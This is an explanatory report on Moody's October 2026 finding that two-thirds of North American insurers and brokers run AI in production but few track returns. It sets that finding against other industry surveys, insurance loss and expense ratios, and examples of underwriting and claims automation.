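# AI at North American insurers: what Moody's found in October 2026 and what is known about the payoff

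## What did Moody's find?

Moody's Ratings, a credit rating agency, found that two-thirds of the North American insurers and insurance brokers it surveyed use artificial intelligence (AI) in live work across core operations, not just in trials. Most of the firms do not consistently track the returns. Recamara (2026) reported both findings in *AI now mainstream at North American insurers, but few can prove the payoff*, published in the trade publication Insurance Business on 18 October 2026.

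That is very little text, and how to interpret it depends largely on what "in production", "core operations" and "returns" mean. "Returns" is the hardest to define, because insurers and brokers make money in different ways.

### How insurers and brokers make money

An insurer (or carrier) collects a premium for taking on a risk and invests the money until it has to pay claims, which can be years later for liability coverage. It can profit from underwriting, if premiums exceed claims and costs, and from the investments. Both went well in 2025. Twenty insurers that Moody's rates reported net income of $69 billion, up 29% from the year before, according to *Strong Underwriting, Investment Income Bolster P/C Income in 2025* (Insurance Journal, 2026).

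A broker places a customer's risk with an insurer and takes a commission or a fee. It does not pay the claims, so a hurricane that wipes out an insurer's profit for the year does little direct damage to the broker. Falling insurance prices do reduce its income, because a commission is usually a percentage of the premium. Mixides (2026) reported in *AI and tech investment to drive next phase of growth for insurance brokers* that Moody's expected slower growth for brokers in 2026 as insurance pricing softened.

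Property and casualty (P&C) insurers, which cover homes, cars, businesses and liability, judge their underwriting by three ratios. Suppose that one of them earns $100 million in premium over a year. It pays $62 million in claims, spends $8 million on investigating and settling those claims (its loss adjustment expense), and spends another $27 million on commissions, salaries and other running costs. Then:

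- loss ratio = (62 + 8) / 100 = 70%
- expense ratio = 27 / 100 = 27%
- combined ratio = 70% + 27% = 97%

Below 100% the insurer makes an underwriting profit, here $3 million. At 103% it would lose $3 million on underwriting, and might still come out ahead on its investments. (Companies differ in the details. Some show loss adjustment expense on a separate line, and some divide their running costs by the premium they wrote in the year instead of the premium they earned.)

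Different AI systems would affect different ratios. Software that helps staff settle claims faster lowers the loss adjustment expense, which is part of the loss ratio, although most people would look for a saving on staff time in the expense ratio. Cutting the $8 million in loss adjustment expense by a tenth would lower the combined ratio from 97% to 96.2%. Software that reduces underwriters' paperwork would lower the expense ratio. A better pricing model should lower claims relative to premium, but only once the policies have run long enough for the claims to come in.

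None of this applies to a broker, which pays no claims and so has no loss ratio. Its gain would have to show up as more business per employee or lower costs for the same commission income. Life insurers mostly don't use the combined ratio either, because their contracts can run for decades. Moody's surveyed insurers and brokers together, so the "returns" it asked about have no common measure.

### What "in production" covers

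An insurer's core operations include underwriting (deciding whether to accept a risk, and on what terms), pricing and claims handling. In August 2026, Moody's named these same areas as ones that AI was beginning to support, according to Mixides (2026) in *AI expected to deliver gradual benefits and new risks for the insurance sector*. The agenda of Moody's *2026 North American Insurance Conference* (2026) listed marketing alongside underwriting and claims. A broker's core work is finding customers, collecting and comparing quotes, and arranging renewals. Recamara's summary doesn't list which operations Moody's counted as core.

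A pilot is a limited trial. Twenty claims adjusters might spend three months using a program that summarises claim files, on one type of policy, while a colleague checks its output. The program is in production once people rely on it in their normal work and somebody has to fix it if it breaks. The term covers any scale of use, from a fraud score that runs on every incoming claim to a summariser that one regional office uses. Datos Insights (2026), a research and advisory firm, came to much the same view after its May forum for insurance technology leaders, reporting that AI has moved into production in claims, underwriting and operations, and that carriers are at different stages of maturity.

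The word "across" is also ambiguous. It could mean that two-thirds of firms have live AI in every core operation, or in at least one. In August, according to Mixides, Moody's described insurers as introducing AI into selected areas, which fits the second reading slightly better.

Moody's two-thirds is a share of firms, not projects. In a cross-industry survey that Carrier Management (2026) covered in August, 62% of insurers' AI pilots reached production, more than in any other industry. The two figures are close only by coincidence, because the survey's figure is a share of pilots. If every pilot independently had a 62% chance of going live, a firm that ran three would have a 1 − 0.38³ ≈ 95% chance of at least one success. The true number would be lower because real pilots are not independent (a firm with messy data will tend to fail at all of them). Still, if one live system were enough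 for a firm to count, two-thirds would not be an especially high figure.

According to Carrier Management, the pilots that advance have a clear business owner, a defined outcome, and agreement on what "production ready" means. A firm that has defined an outcome can check the system against it, so it is a bit puzzling that so many firms would put systems into use and then not track the returns. One possible explanation is that the outcome was technical, such as the accuracy of the summaries, and nobody put a dollar figure on it.

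### Who Moody's is, and how much the survey can bear

The survey is most likely the work of Moody's Ratings (formerly Moody's Investors Service), a credit rating agency that publishes opinions on how likely borrowers are to repay. Insurance Business filed its article under Moody's Ratings, but the headline has only "Moody's", which is also the current name of the group's data and software business, formerly Moody's Analytics.

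The agency earns its revenue mainly from fees for assigning and monitoring credit ratings, according to the company's *Segment Information* note. The other business sells to the firms that the survey is about. Moody's offers insurers, reinsurers (which insure the insurers) and brokers data on more than 450 million public, private and government entities and 65 million business locations. *Casualty and financial lines insurance solutions* describes CoMeta, a Moody's platform that models how a single source of liability could produce losses across many policies at once. The group also bought CAPE Analytics, which provides AI-based information on property risk, in January 2025, according to a quarterly filing by Moody's (2026). Moody's also advertises AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, as part of its data products.

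The Moody's group as a whole benefits if insurers think of AI as normal, which is a reason for some caution about the first finding, though probably not much. The rating agency is not the part of the group that sells the software, and reporting that most insurers don't know what they are getting for their money is unlikely to help sell it.

The respondents' own motives may be a larger problem. They were presumably describing their own firms, and some may have been doing so to the agency that rates their debt. Few executives in that position want to look behind the times, which would push the two-thirds figure up. It is also slightly embarrassing to admit to not tracking, so if the answers are wrong, the real share of firms that do not track is probably higher than reported.

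Much of what a reader would want in order to weigh the survey is missing from Recamara's headline and summary line:

- the title and date of Moody's own report
- the number of firms that answered
- the split between insurers and brokers, and between P&C and life
- the wording of the questions
- any result beyond the two findings

The two-thirds figure is much less precise if few firms answered. Moody's Ratings had answers from 21 organisations in its 2025 survey on AI in the Asia-Pacific region, as Asia Insurance Review (2025) reported in *APAC insurers are using AI extensively despite technological challenges*. If the North American survey were that small, two-thirds would be 14 firms, and the usual 95% interval would run from about 45% to 83%. With 200 firms, it would run from about 60% to 73%. These ranges assume a random sample, which surveys of this kind rarely have. Moody's may have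 asked mostly companies that it rates, though this is only a guess. If so, the answers lean towards large firms, which have larger technology budgets than small local insurers.

### Not tracked, absent, or impossible to prove

If an insurer pays $1 million a year for a program that summarises claim files, the return on investment is the program's benefit minus its cost, divided by its cost, over a stated period. The insurer could be unable to quote that number for several reasons.

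An insurer that doesn't track its return on AI could still have an excellent one. Perhaps nobody recorded how long a file took before the insurer started using the program, and nobody checks now.

Or the adjusters do finish each file sooner, but the payroll and the number of claims they settle stay the same. They spend the freed time on longer breaks, or on more careful work that nobody puts a dollar value on. The company has spent $1 million without cutting costs or raising output, so the financial return is *absent*, whether or not anyone has noticed.

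Or the company may keep careful records and find that handling costs fell by 5% in a mild year with few complicated claims. The program may well have helped, but the company cannot separate its effect from the weather's, so it cannot prove a return even if there was one.

According to Recamara's summary, Moody's found that most firms "don't consistently track returns". This finding is about record-keeping, and it is compatible with large gains, no gains or losses. The headline makes a stronger claim, that few "can prove the payoff". That is arguably fair, since a firm without records has no proof at hand. But "can't prove" suggests that firms tried and failed, and it assumes that there is a payoff to prove. Moody's may have results that justify the stronger wording, but the summary line alone does not.

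The claim about tracking is weaker than it looks, because a firm that does not track its returns "consistently" may still know something about them. It might measure the returns on its fraud model every quarter but never those on its summariser, or it might have done a thorough study at launch and then stopped.

It is also unclear which firms "most" refers to. In a hypothetical survey of 90 firms, 60 with AI in production and 30 without, a majority of 48 might say that they do not consistently track returns. But the 30 firms without live AI have hardly anything to track, and if all of them are among the 48, only 18 of the 60 actual users, or 30%, do not track returns consistently. If Moody's asked only firms with AI in production, "most" would mean at least 31 of the 60. The finding could be reported in the same words in both cases, and only the wording of the survey question would show which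 one applies.

In August 2026, two months before its October finding, Moody's judged that AI was delivering tangible gains for P&C insurers, while measurable gains across banks, insurers and asset managers remained modest, as Musselwhite (2026) reported in *Retail P&C most vulnerable to AI disruption within insurance sector*. These are the agency's judgements, not measurements of any particular insurer, but they suggest that Moody's did not mean in October that AI brings insurers no returns.

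Evidence that insurers have trouble proving that AI pays off comes from sources other than Moody's. In one survey, which Insurance Journal (2026) covered in May, 63% of respondents saw a small improvement in workforce productivity and satisfaction, but only 13% were very confident that their organisation could measure the return on AI accurately.

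## What does AI do inside an insurer or a broker?

A firm with "AI in production" might have a statistical pricing model or a program that answers the phone. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency that specialises in insurers, distinguished three kinds of AI when he spoke to US state insurance regulators in August 2026. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026), an account by a company that sells claims software, reports his definitions and examples:

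- A predictive model scores, ranks or classifies things. Insurers use such models to set prices, flag possible fraud and sort incoming claims.
- Generative AI produces content, such as a summary of the notes on a claim or a draft letter.
- An AI agent works through several steps with tools. It might look up a policy, update a record and pass the claim to the right person.

One piece of work can involve all three. Imsirovic thought that risk depends less on the label than on how important the decision is and how freely the system acts. He was less worried about a system that summarizes a claim for an adjuster to check than about one that pays the claim.

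### Pricing models are much older than chatbots

Insurers were using predictive models decades before generative AI. A common one in car insurance is the generalized linear model (GLM), which statisticians introduced in 1972. In its usual form, it multiplies a base amount by a factor for each characteristic of the driver and the car. The insurer estimates these factors from past claims. If the base is $800 a year and the factors are 1.5 for a driver under 25, 0.9 for a car kept in a garage and 1.2 for the neighbourhood, the expected claims cost is 800 × 1.5 × 0.9 × 1.2 = $1,296. The insurer then adds its expenses and a profit margin to get a price.

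State regulators' surveys differ on whether generalized linear models (GLMs) count as AI. Regulators left GLMs out when they surveyed car and home insurers about AI, but counted them for life and health insurers, according to *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025). An insurer whose only model was a GLM would therefore have counted as an AI user only in the life and health surveys.

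If Moody's had counted GLMs as AI, nearly every P&C insurer should have qualified as a user, and two-thirds would look like a low share. The firms that answered were probably thinking of newer tools, although the sample also included brokers, which have less use for pricing models and may have lowered the share.

### A commercial policy, from submission to issue

Suppose a furniture maker wants to insure two workshops and a warehouse. Its broker emails an insurer an application form, a spreadsheet of the buildings and five years of claims history, perhaps forty pages altogether. This bundle is called the submission, and every broker lays it out differently.

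The insurer first has to get data out of emails, PDFs and images. A generative model converts these into filled-in fields for the underwriting system, such as addresses, construction dates and past losses. Hartford Business Journal's *Insurers making strides to implement AI across operations* describes this use, drawing on a study by Information Services Group (ISG), a technology research firm. ISG surveyed 28 vendors and service providers, so its study is better evidence of what the products can do than of what insurers do with them. But *Submission intake is insurance transformation's biggest headache* (Davis, 2026) reports that insurance executives also see document intake as the first place where AI is bringing benefits, though it still stalls in places.

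An underwriter or an assistant would normally correct any fields that look wrong. The saving is in staff time, so it shows up in the expense ratio, but mistakes can raise the loss ratio. If a warehouse is entered as having sprinklers when it has none, the insurer charges too little for the fire risk.

The next step is clearance, which means checking whether the insurer already covers this customer or has received the same risk from another broker. Software then triages the submission, ranking it by how well it fits what the insurer wants to cover and sometimes by how likely the customer is to buy. A predictive model or a set of fixed rules does the ranking, though generative AI may supply the inputs. *Underwriting mindset reshapes specialty submission triage at Upland* (Davis, 2026) reports that Upland, a specialty insurer, uses AI for clearance and colour-codes its submissions so that brokers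 get a first quote faster.

Underwriters still choose, in principle, which submissions to work on, but they may never properly review one that the triage software gives the worst colour. In that case, the software has more or less made the decision.

Triage can lower the expense ratio without cutting any costs. The earlier insurer, with $100 million in premium and $27 million in running costs, might pay $15 million of those costs in commission. If the same staff get through more submissions and write 10% more premium, commission rises to $16.5 million and the other $12 million doesn't change. The expense ratio falls from 27% to 28.5 / 110 ≈ 25.9%. This is a gain only if the additional customers are about as good a risk as the existing ones. If they have more fires, the loss ratio could rise enough to cancel it.

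Insurers use predictive models mainly in pricing. A model estimates the expected claims cost from the location, construction and claims history of the furniture maker's buildings. The underwriter can usually depart from the resulting price within limits the insurer sets, because two workshops with the same data may have very different housekeeping. A better model should improve the loss ratio, because the insurer either charges bad risks more or loses them to a competitor.

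The underwriter now accepts the risk, declines it or asks for changes. Generative AI can put the relevant facts on one page, and an AI agent can compare them with the insurer's guidelines and recommend an answer. Faster decisions improve the expense ratio, and better ones improve the loss ratio. It is unclear how often software makes the whole decision. ISG described agents that in some cases turn a submission into a quote on their own. S&P Global (2026), reporting on an insurance technology conference in London, found tools that organise incoming information for underwriters more persuasive than fully automated underwriting.

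If the customer accepts the quote, the insurer issues the policy. Software fills in the contract from the agreed terms and sends it to the broker, usually after an employee has checked anything non-standard. Templates can do most of this without AI, but generative AI can help compare the final wording with the quote. Any saving lowers the expense ratio.

### AIG's underwriting tools

American International Group (AIG), a large commercial insurer, has automated much of the early part of this process. Coverager's *AIG to roll out AIG Assist across Lexington by end of 2025* (2025) reports that the company's generative AI tool, AIG Assist, extracts data from brokers' submissions, organises the documents and shows underwriters the main facts about the risk. AIG introduced it in late 2024 in its North American business covering risks such as directors' liability. Carrier Management reported that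 by spring 2025 AIG was using AI to review every submission from private and non-profit organisations without adding underwriters.

AIG is now working on the later steps. Its chief executive, Peter Zaffino, described a team of agents in *AI advancing faster than expected as AIG builds multi-agentic solution* (Musselwhite, 2026). One agent might extract the data, another compare the risk with AIG's guidelines, and another compare the price with the targets for the whole portfolio. A further agent would combine their work for the underwriter. Zaffino said human oversight would remain essential and AIG would be able to watch each agent and intervene. In May 2026 AIG was still beta testing the system, so it was further from normal use than AIG Assist.

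These tools have no separate line in the accounts. AIG's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator, divides expenses into losses and loss adjustment expenses, commissions and other selling and servicing costs, general operating expenses, and interest. Savings from faster data extraction would most likely show up in general operating expenses, which also include pay rises and office rents.

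### What 350 underwriters said

*Underwriters say AI is saving time, not improving decisions* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September 2026 on a survey of senior commercial underwriters. The company hyperexponential, which sells underwriting and pricing software, hired the research firm Coleman Parkes to run the survey. In June, Coleman Parkes questioned 350 people, from senior underwriters to chief underwriting officers, 57% of them in the United States and 43% in the United Kingdom.

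The headline is stronger than the result. The question, as printed in hyperexponential's *Underwriting edge report 2026* (2026), was "Where has AI delivered the most meaningful value in your underwriting to date?" The answers were:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Saving time on manual admin | 51% |
| Automating workflow actions | 25% |
| Improving the quality of decisions | 21% |
| No value delivered | 3% |

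The shares add up to 100%, so each person seems to have picked one answer. An underwriter who thought that AI had saved a lot of time and improved decisions a little would have picked time savings. About a fifth therefore put better decisions first, but the other four-fifths may also have seen some improvement. The press release, hyperexponential's *Underwriters say losing senior judgment is their biggest fear* (2026), nevertheless also describes the 21% as the share who say AI has improved decision quality.

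The sponsor has an interest in the stronger reading, that insurers have bought speed when they needed judgment, because it markets its product as a way to amplify underwriters' judgment. Rosanes also warned readers about this interest. The ranking is still believable, partly because an underwriter notices an hour saved on the same day but may wait years to find out whether a decision was good.

Saving time and improving decisions also overlap more than the question suggests. When Coleman Parkes asked what damages decisions, the most common answer was inconsistent data (44%), followed by pressure to close deals quickly (38%) and too little context on similar past risks (35%). Good data extraction should help with inconsistent data. The person who no longer has to retype the spreadsheet would see it as an admin saving, even if it also led to a better price.

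For every task in the survey, underwriters' top choice was to have AI make suggestions for them to approve. Even for data intake, the task on which they trusted AI most, only 34% were comfortable with it working entirely on its own.

Chief underwriting officers were more than twice as likely as senior and lead underwriters to say that AI felt fully integrated into their workflow (29% compared with 12%). Executives probably answered the Moody's survey for their firms. If so, they may have had a more favorable view of what was "in production" than the people doing the work.

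### A car claim, from the first call to payment

If another driver runs into the back of a car insured by Travelers, a large US insurer, the owner phones to report it. Insurers call this report the first notice of loss. Travelers (2026) announced in February that an AI agent built with OpenAI's models was taking these calls for car damage. The agent uses the caller's account of the accident and the policy record to file a claim.

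The agent can answer questions about the policy and help the caller decide whether to file. For example, filing would be pointless for $400 of damage with a $500 deductible. It then sends the customer to a website or app to upload photos, start an appraisal, book a repair and reserve a rental car. No employee has to approve the filing, but the customer can ask for a live specialist at any point. Travelers said it was retraining call-centre staff for other roles. According to OpenAI (2026), the agent started in eight states and went countrywide within two months, and claim professionals keep the more complex cases.

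This goes further than the lower-stakes work, such as research and answering common questions, that Imsirovic said he usually saw agents do at insurers. But filing a claim still carries much lower stakes than deciding whether to pay it.

Travelers' chief executive, Alan Schnitzer, told investors that savings in claims handling show up in the loss adjustment expense, as Carrier Management reported in January 2026. He also said that the number of claims call-centre staff had fallen by a third. The voice agent was just starting then, so earlier automation probably accounts for most of the fall.

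The insurer then receives paperwork, such as a police report, a letter from the other driver and a repair shop's invoice. Generative AI can write a short summary of these for the adjuster, who remains responsible for the claim. This again saves on loss adjustment expense, but an omission from the summary could change the claim payment.

Some car insurers used AI to help adjusters before generative models were common. In 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, nearly half of the car insurers that regulators surveyed were already using AI as an information source for adjusters, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026).

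An image model (a predictive model that works on photographs) estimates the repair cost from the customer's pictures. An appraiser or the repair shop can correct the estimate, which matters because photos can miss damage, such as a broken sensor behind a bumper. Fewer visits by appraisers would reduce the loss adjustment expense, and more accurate estimates would raise or lower claims payments.

A fraud model then scores the claim. It might use the timing of the accident, the customer's earlier claims and inconsistencies in the written account. Insurers use these scores to send suspicious claims to investigators and speed up those that look safe. Cole and colleagues found that fraud and claims models more often support human decisions than replace them.

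Fraud detection raises some of an insurer's expenses and lowers others. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 claims, 200 are fraudulent. A model flags 500 claims, including 120 of the fraudulent ones. Investigating the flagged claims at $500 each adds $250,000 to the loss adjustment expense. If investigators can prove fraud in 60 cases and the insurer avoids paying $8,000 on each, it saves $480,000 in claims, for a net gain of $230,000. This calculation leaves out the longer wait for payment for 380 honest customers, who may not be a random group. Cole and colleagues describe a lawsuit alleging that State Farm's algorithms for fraud detection and claims processing discriminated against Black homeowners.

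The insurer also sets a reserve, the amount it expects the claim to cost. A predictive model can estimate this from the damage, any injuries and the history of similar claims, and the adjuster or an actuary can override it. The reserve counts as a loss before the insurer has paid anything, so a better estimate can change this year's loss ratio without changing what the claim costs. Suppose the claim ends up costing $7,000. If the insurer first reserves $5,000, it books $5,000 this year and $2,000 next year. With a perfect estimate, it would book all $7,000 this year, and this year's loss ratio would look worse.

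McKinsey's *How AI will reshape the economics of insurance* argues that better reserving is valuable because insurers that are less uncertain about their costs can price less conservatively. That seems right, but the benefit would come through future sales and be hard to trace to a reserving model.

Finally, an employee or a system approves the payment. Straight-through processing means a claim goes from filing to payment without an employee handling it. More than half of Travelers' claims are eligible for it, and customers choose it about two-thirds of the time, according to Coverager's *Travelers leans into AI, reaffirms confidence in IAs*, so at least a third of all claims go through this way. Fixed rules can do this without AI, for example by paying every windshield claim under $600. ISG described AI agents that check coverage and approve simple settlements up to a set limit, while people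 handle the rest. Both approaches lower handling costs, but a system that slightly overpays every claim could easily cost more than it saves.

The other driver was at fault in this example, so Travelers would try to recover its money from that driver's insurer, which is called subrogation. Predictive models can pick out claims with a good chance of recovery for staff to pursue. Cole and colleagues reported that nearly 23% of home insurers in a 2023 survey were using AI for subrogation, more than for any other claims task.

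### Customer service, software and brokers' own work

Insurers use much of their AI for general work that isn't tied to a particular policy or claim. For example, a generative AI chatbot can tell customers when a payment is due and pass the questions it can't handle to staff. Any savings from this are reflected in the expense ratio. When the chatbot answers a question about a claim, the cost counts as a loss adjustment expense, so one system can affect two ratios.

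Software development is another large use. In January 2026 Travelers (2026) announced that it was giving nearly 10,000 engineers, data scientists, analysts and product owners assistants based on Anthropic's Claude. The assistant uses an engineer's request and the existing code to write new code, which the engineer reviews and tests. This would directly reduce operating expenses if Travelers spent less on software as a result, but it may well build more software instead. *New Economist Impact report finds AI is reshaping insurance*, an announcement by SAS, the software company that sponsored the research, says that insurers often put freed-up resources into new tools or into handling more claims. Travelers also wants to speed up its work on machine-learning models, so a generative assistant might help build a better pricing model, whose benefit would appear in the loss ratio.

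The furniture maker's broker can start using generative AI before the submission, to extract the client's details from old policies and fill in several insurers' application forms. The AI can also set the quotes side by side. A predictive model could suggest which insurers are likely to want the business. The broker checks the comparison and advises the client, who decides. The process is slightly redundant, because the broker's software turns data into a PDF and the insurer's software turns it back into data.

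McKinsey expects AI to make it cheaper for brokers to quote, explain and service complex policies. But it also describes a scenario in which commissions shrink and insurers take back some of the margin. If the average commission fell from 15% of premium to 14%, largely because of AI that brokers had paid for, an insurer's expense ratio would improve by one percentage point.

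## Do other surveys agree that AI is mainstream at insurers?

Other surveys mostly agree, if "mainstream" means that a typical insurer has at least one AI system in live use. Figures are much lower for wide use, or for a single task such as processing claims. One large survey found that most P&C insurers are still at the trial stage.

The nearest match to Moody's is *AI Implementations in Insurance 2026* (2026), from the research firm Datos Insights. It reports that most carriers have AI in production, based on the answers of 42 senior technology leaders at US insurers. Verisk, which sells data and software to insurers, got a similar result for underwriting alone. In its survey with the conference organiser Reuters Events, 70% of respondents had AI in full production there. Reuters Events' *Moving Beyond the Pilot* gives the sample as 130 insurance professionals.

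The *World Property and Casualty Insurance Report 2026* (2026), from the consulting and technology company Capgemini, suggests that AI is not yet mainstream. It found that 60% of property and casualty insurers were still exploring AI or running a proof of concept (a small trial of whether an idea works). In *Different by Design* (2026), the asset manager BlackRock got two different answers depending on whom it asked. Moody's Asia-Pacific survey, which Asia Insurance Review covered in 2025, has the highest figure of all.

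| Sponsor, and what it sells | Date | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's (credit ratings), reported by Asia Insurance Review | October 2025 | 21 organisations in five Asian markets: 12 life insurers, 9 P&C | Using AI | Over 80% |
| Verisk (data and underwriting software) | Undated, probably late 2025 | 130 insurance professionals | AI in full production for underwriting | 70% |
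| Datos Insights (research and advice) | Early 2026 | 42 senior technology leaders at US insurers | AI in production | "Most" |
| Capgemini (consulting and AI services) | December 2025 to March 2026 | 344 senior P&C executives in 18 countries and territories | Still in exploration or proof of concept | 60% |
| BlackRock (asset management) | Data as of August 2026 | 463 insurance investment professionals in 31 countries | At least one scaled AI use | 73% of top executives, 51% of others |
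| Moody's (credit ratings) | October 2026 | North American insurers and brokers | AI in production across core operations | Two-thirds |

Capgemini's 60% leaves at most 40% of P&C insurers past the trial stage, close to the 41% of firms that told AM Best they were actively using AI across core business areas. Moody's figure of two-thirds is much higher, but both it and Capgemini's could be right, because the two surveyed different firms and probably counted different things.

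### One live system or wide use

Krantz (2026), an adviser at Datos Insights, summarised a first-quarter 2026 survey of North American P&C executives. Most carriers had AI in production, but almost none had adopted it widely. The most common live uses all involved reading and summarising documents.

The figures for particular tasks are lower still. Earnix, which sells pricing software to insurers, surveyed 400 insurance executives around the world and found that 23% of insurers use AI to process claims, 18% to issue policies and 15% to predict which customers will leave. These figures give only a rough idea of how many insurers have any live AI. If 20% of insurers used AI for each of five tasks, the share using it for at least one could be as low as 20%, if the same insurers used it for all five, or as high as 100%, if each insurer used it for only one.

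BlackRock's wording falls somewhere in between. An insurer needs only one use of AI, but that use must be scaled, so a tool in one regional office should not count. Respondents presumably decided for themselves how large a use had to be to qualify as scaled.

AI agents are much rarer than AI in general. Seven of the 42 insurers in the Datos Insights survey (17%) were running them, and agents had barely existed in insurers' operations a year earlier. A survey on generative AI by EIOPA, the European Union's insurance regulator, identified 957 use cases, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Only 84 of these (about 9%) involved agents, most of them in early development. The two percentages aren't comparable, because the first is a share of insurers and the second is a share of use cases.

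### What counts as AI, and at which insurers

Capgemini defines AI broadly, including predictive analytics and machine-learning models as well as generative AI and agents. Under that definition, it is hard to believe that 60% of P&C insurers have got no further than trials. Insurance Journal reported in March that all the personal car insurers and nearly all the home insurers in a 2026 survey by WTW, a broker and consulting firm, already used advanced pricing analytics. Capgemini also surveyed commercial insurers, which probably use these analytics less, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

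Capgemini's methodology is a more likely explanation. Its maturity score was based partly on each firm's stage of adoption for generative AI and agents, and that part of the score left out older models. If the 60% comes from the same question, a car insurer that has set its prices with machine learning for ten years but is still testing a chatbot would count as stuck in trials. Moody's could easily have counted the same insurer as having AI in production.

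If respondents to WTW's survey carry out their plans, the use of AI and machine learning in newer areas (underwriting, claims and customer service) will double or even triple by 2028. That means at most about half of them use it in those areas today, or a third where use would triple. Both shares are below Moody's two-thirds, although Moody's may have counted any insurer with a single live use anywhere in the firm.

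WTW also found that larger insurers and those focused on personal lines (cover for individuals, such as car and home insurance) were ahead, while smaller and specialty insurers had made less progress in some areas. A large car insurer has millions of similar policies, so its models can learn from many past claims, and saving a dollar per policy adds up. A specialty insurer, such as one that covers racehorses, has too few policies to benefit in the same way. Moody's reached a similar view of Asia, where motor and health insurance led in AI adoption because they involve so much data, according to Asia Insurance Review.

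Larger organisations are also further ahead with AI agents outside insurance. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a McKinsey survey of companies in all industries, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

Because of this, the answer depends on how many small insurers are in the sample. Suppose that a market has 10 large insurers, all with live AI, and 90 small ones, of which 36 have it:

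- Counting every firm once, 46 of 100 insurers have live AI, or 46%.
- If the large insurers collect 70% of the premium and the small ones are all the same size, the firms with live AI collect 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 82% of the premium.
- A survey that reached all 10 large insurers and a typical 10 of the small ones would find about 14 users among 20 firms, or 70%.

The 82% is more useful to someone who wants to know whether their own insurer is likely to use AI, and the 46% to someone who sells software to small insurers. The 70% isn't very useful to either of them, but most of these surveys produce that kind of number. In the previous edition of BlackRock's survey, *Opportunity Amid Uncertainty* (2025), the smallest category of company had between $1 billion and $10 billion in assets, so small local insurers were probably missing altogether.

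### The respondent's rank

BlackRock's 2026 survey has the clearest evidence that answers vary with rank. Among C-suite respondents (chief executives, chief investment officers and others at the top of the firm), 73% reported at least one scaled AI use, compared with 51% of everyone else. Insurance Business' *Insurance C-suites see far more AI progress than senior managers do* (2026) reported this 22-point gap in October, when carriers and brokers were citing AI in job cuts.

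The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If a third of the 463 respondents were in the C-suite, its margin of error would be about 9 points either way, so the difference would still be at least about 13 points.

Top executives may be too optimistic, since they approve the AI projects and hear about progress from people who want the budget renewed. The lower-ranking respondents could also be wrong. In the 2025 edition, those below the C-suite held investment posts, and BlackRock again described its respondents as investment professionals in 2026. Someone who buys bonds for an insurer may not know what AI the claims department uses. The two groups may also work for different companies, so some of the gap could be a real difference between firms.

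Rank made a similar difference in hyperexponential's survey, where all the respondents worked in underwriting. Unfamiliarity with other departments can't explain that difference, so optimism among senior respondents probably explains some of the gap in BlackRock's survey too.

Respondents' seniority alone can change a survey's headline figure substantially. Based on BlackRock's percentages, the combined result would be two-thirds, the same as Moody's, if nearly three-quarters of the sample were C-suite, and about 55% if one-fifth were. Most of the technology leaders who answered Datos Insights were chief information officers, chief technology officers or senior vice presidents of IT. They are well placed to know which AI systems are live, but they are also responsible for deploying them.

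AI can be in use without changing many employees' work. Capgemini reported that 47% of employees with access to AI tools saw no change in their working day even after 18 months.

Executives also seem to misjudge where their firm stands. In the cross-industry survey that Carrier Management covered in August, 76% of insurers believed they were ahead of the competition, though at most half can be ahead of the median insurer. The survey's scoring put 6% among the leaders and 72% in a middle group of followers, with little real difference in adoption across the industry. Krantz said carriers that think AI is giving them an edge "are probably wrong".

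### What the sponsors sell

Verisk promotes its Underwriting Assistant product in the white paper that presents the survey. The form for downloading the paper from Reuters Events includes a box that lets readers agree to have their contact details passed to Verisk. An underwriting manager who reads that 70% of other firms are already in full production has a reason to contact a software company such as Verisk.

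Capgemini has a commercial interest in reporting that insurers are making slow progress with AI. Its report ends with a description of its services, which include helping insurers "break out of the AI purgatory". An insurer that already used AI across its business would have less need for that help.

The optimistic survey comes from a company that sells underwriting software, and the pessimistic one from a company that sells help to insurers whose projects have stalled. Both companies could have reached their results without inventing anything, because a sponsor has plenty of freedom to choose whom to ask, what to count and which number to put first.

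Capgemini's May press release, *AI trailblazers see higher revenue growth while broader P&C industry lags* (2026), describes "only 10% of the industry successfully scaling AI". The full report's methodology defines this group, the "trailblazers", as the firms in the top 10% on Capgemini's maturity score. The figure would therefore be about 10% whether every insurer in the sample had scaled AI or none had.

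Neither the 60% nor BlackRock's gap has this problem. BlackRock also has less at stake in the answer, since it mainly manages insurers' money.

### How much could be chance?

The earlier range of 45% to 83% for 14 firms out of 21 is a Wilson interval. This is a standard way to work out which true shares are reasonably compatible with the result of a random sample, and it behaves better in small samples than the usual "plus or minus" formula. For a sample share p and a sample size n, it runs between the two values of

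(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 14/21 and n = 21, this comes to (0.758 ± 0.221) / 1.183, or about 45% to 83%. AI could be a minority practice or nearly universal. If 100 of 150 firms say yes, the share is still two-thirds but the interval narrows to about 59% to 74%.

Both samples are illustrations, not guesses at the size of Moody's October survey.

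Moody's Asia-Pacific survey had 21 respondents, so each one accounted for almost five percentage points. If "over 80%" means 17 of the 21, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 92%, which is too wide to show whether Asia-Pacific insurers are ahead of North American ones. The surveys are also hard to compare because Moody's asked about using AI in one and having it in production in the other.

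The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for who chose to answer, which could easily be the larger problem. Suppose exactly half of 1,000 insurers have AI in production, and 20% of the users answer a survey about AI but only 10% of the non-users do, because they have less to say. The respondents would be 100 users and 50 non-users, so measured adoption would be 67%, with the same interval of 59% to 74%, well above the true figure of 50%. A larger survey with the same response rates would narrow the interval around the wrong number.

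### Brokers and independent agents

Moody's grouped brokers with insurers, and it isn't clear which group raised the average. In Verisk's survey, reinsurers and brokers reported relying most on AI assistance in underwriting. Verisk suggests that brokers find it useful for comparing insurers' offers.

AI adoption looks very different at small firms. Independent agents, like brokers, sell policies from several insurers, and they often work in small local agencies. Most in the United States now use AI at work, but few agencies have formally adopted it, according to *Agents are using AI. Their agencies mostly aren't* (Sellers, 2026).

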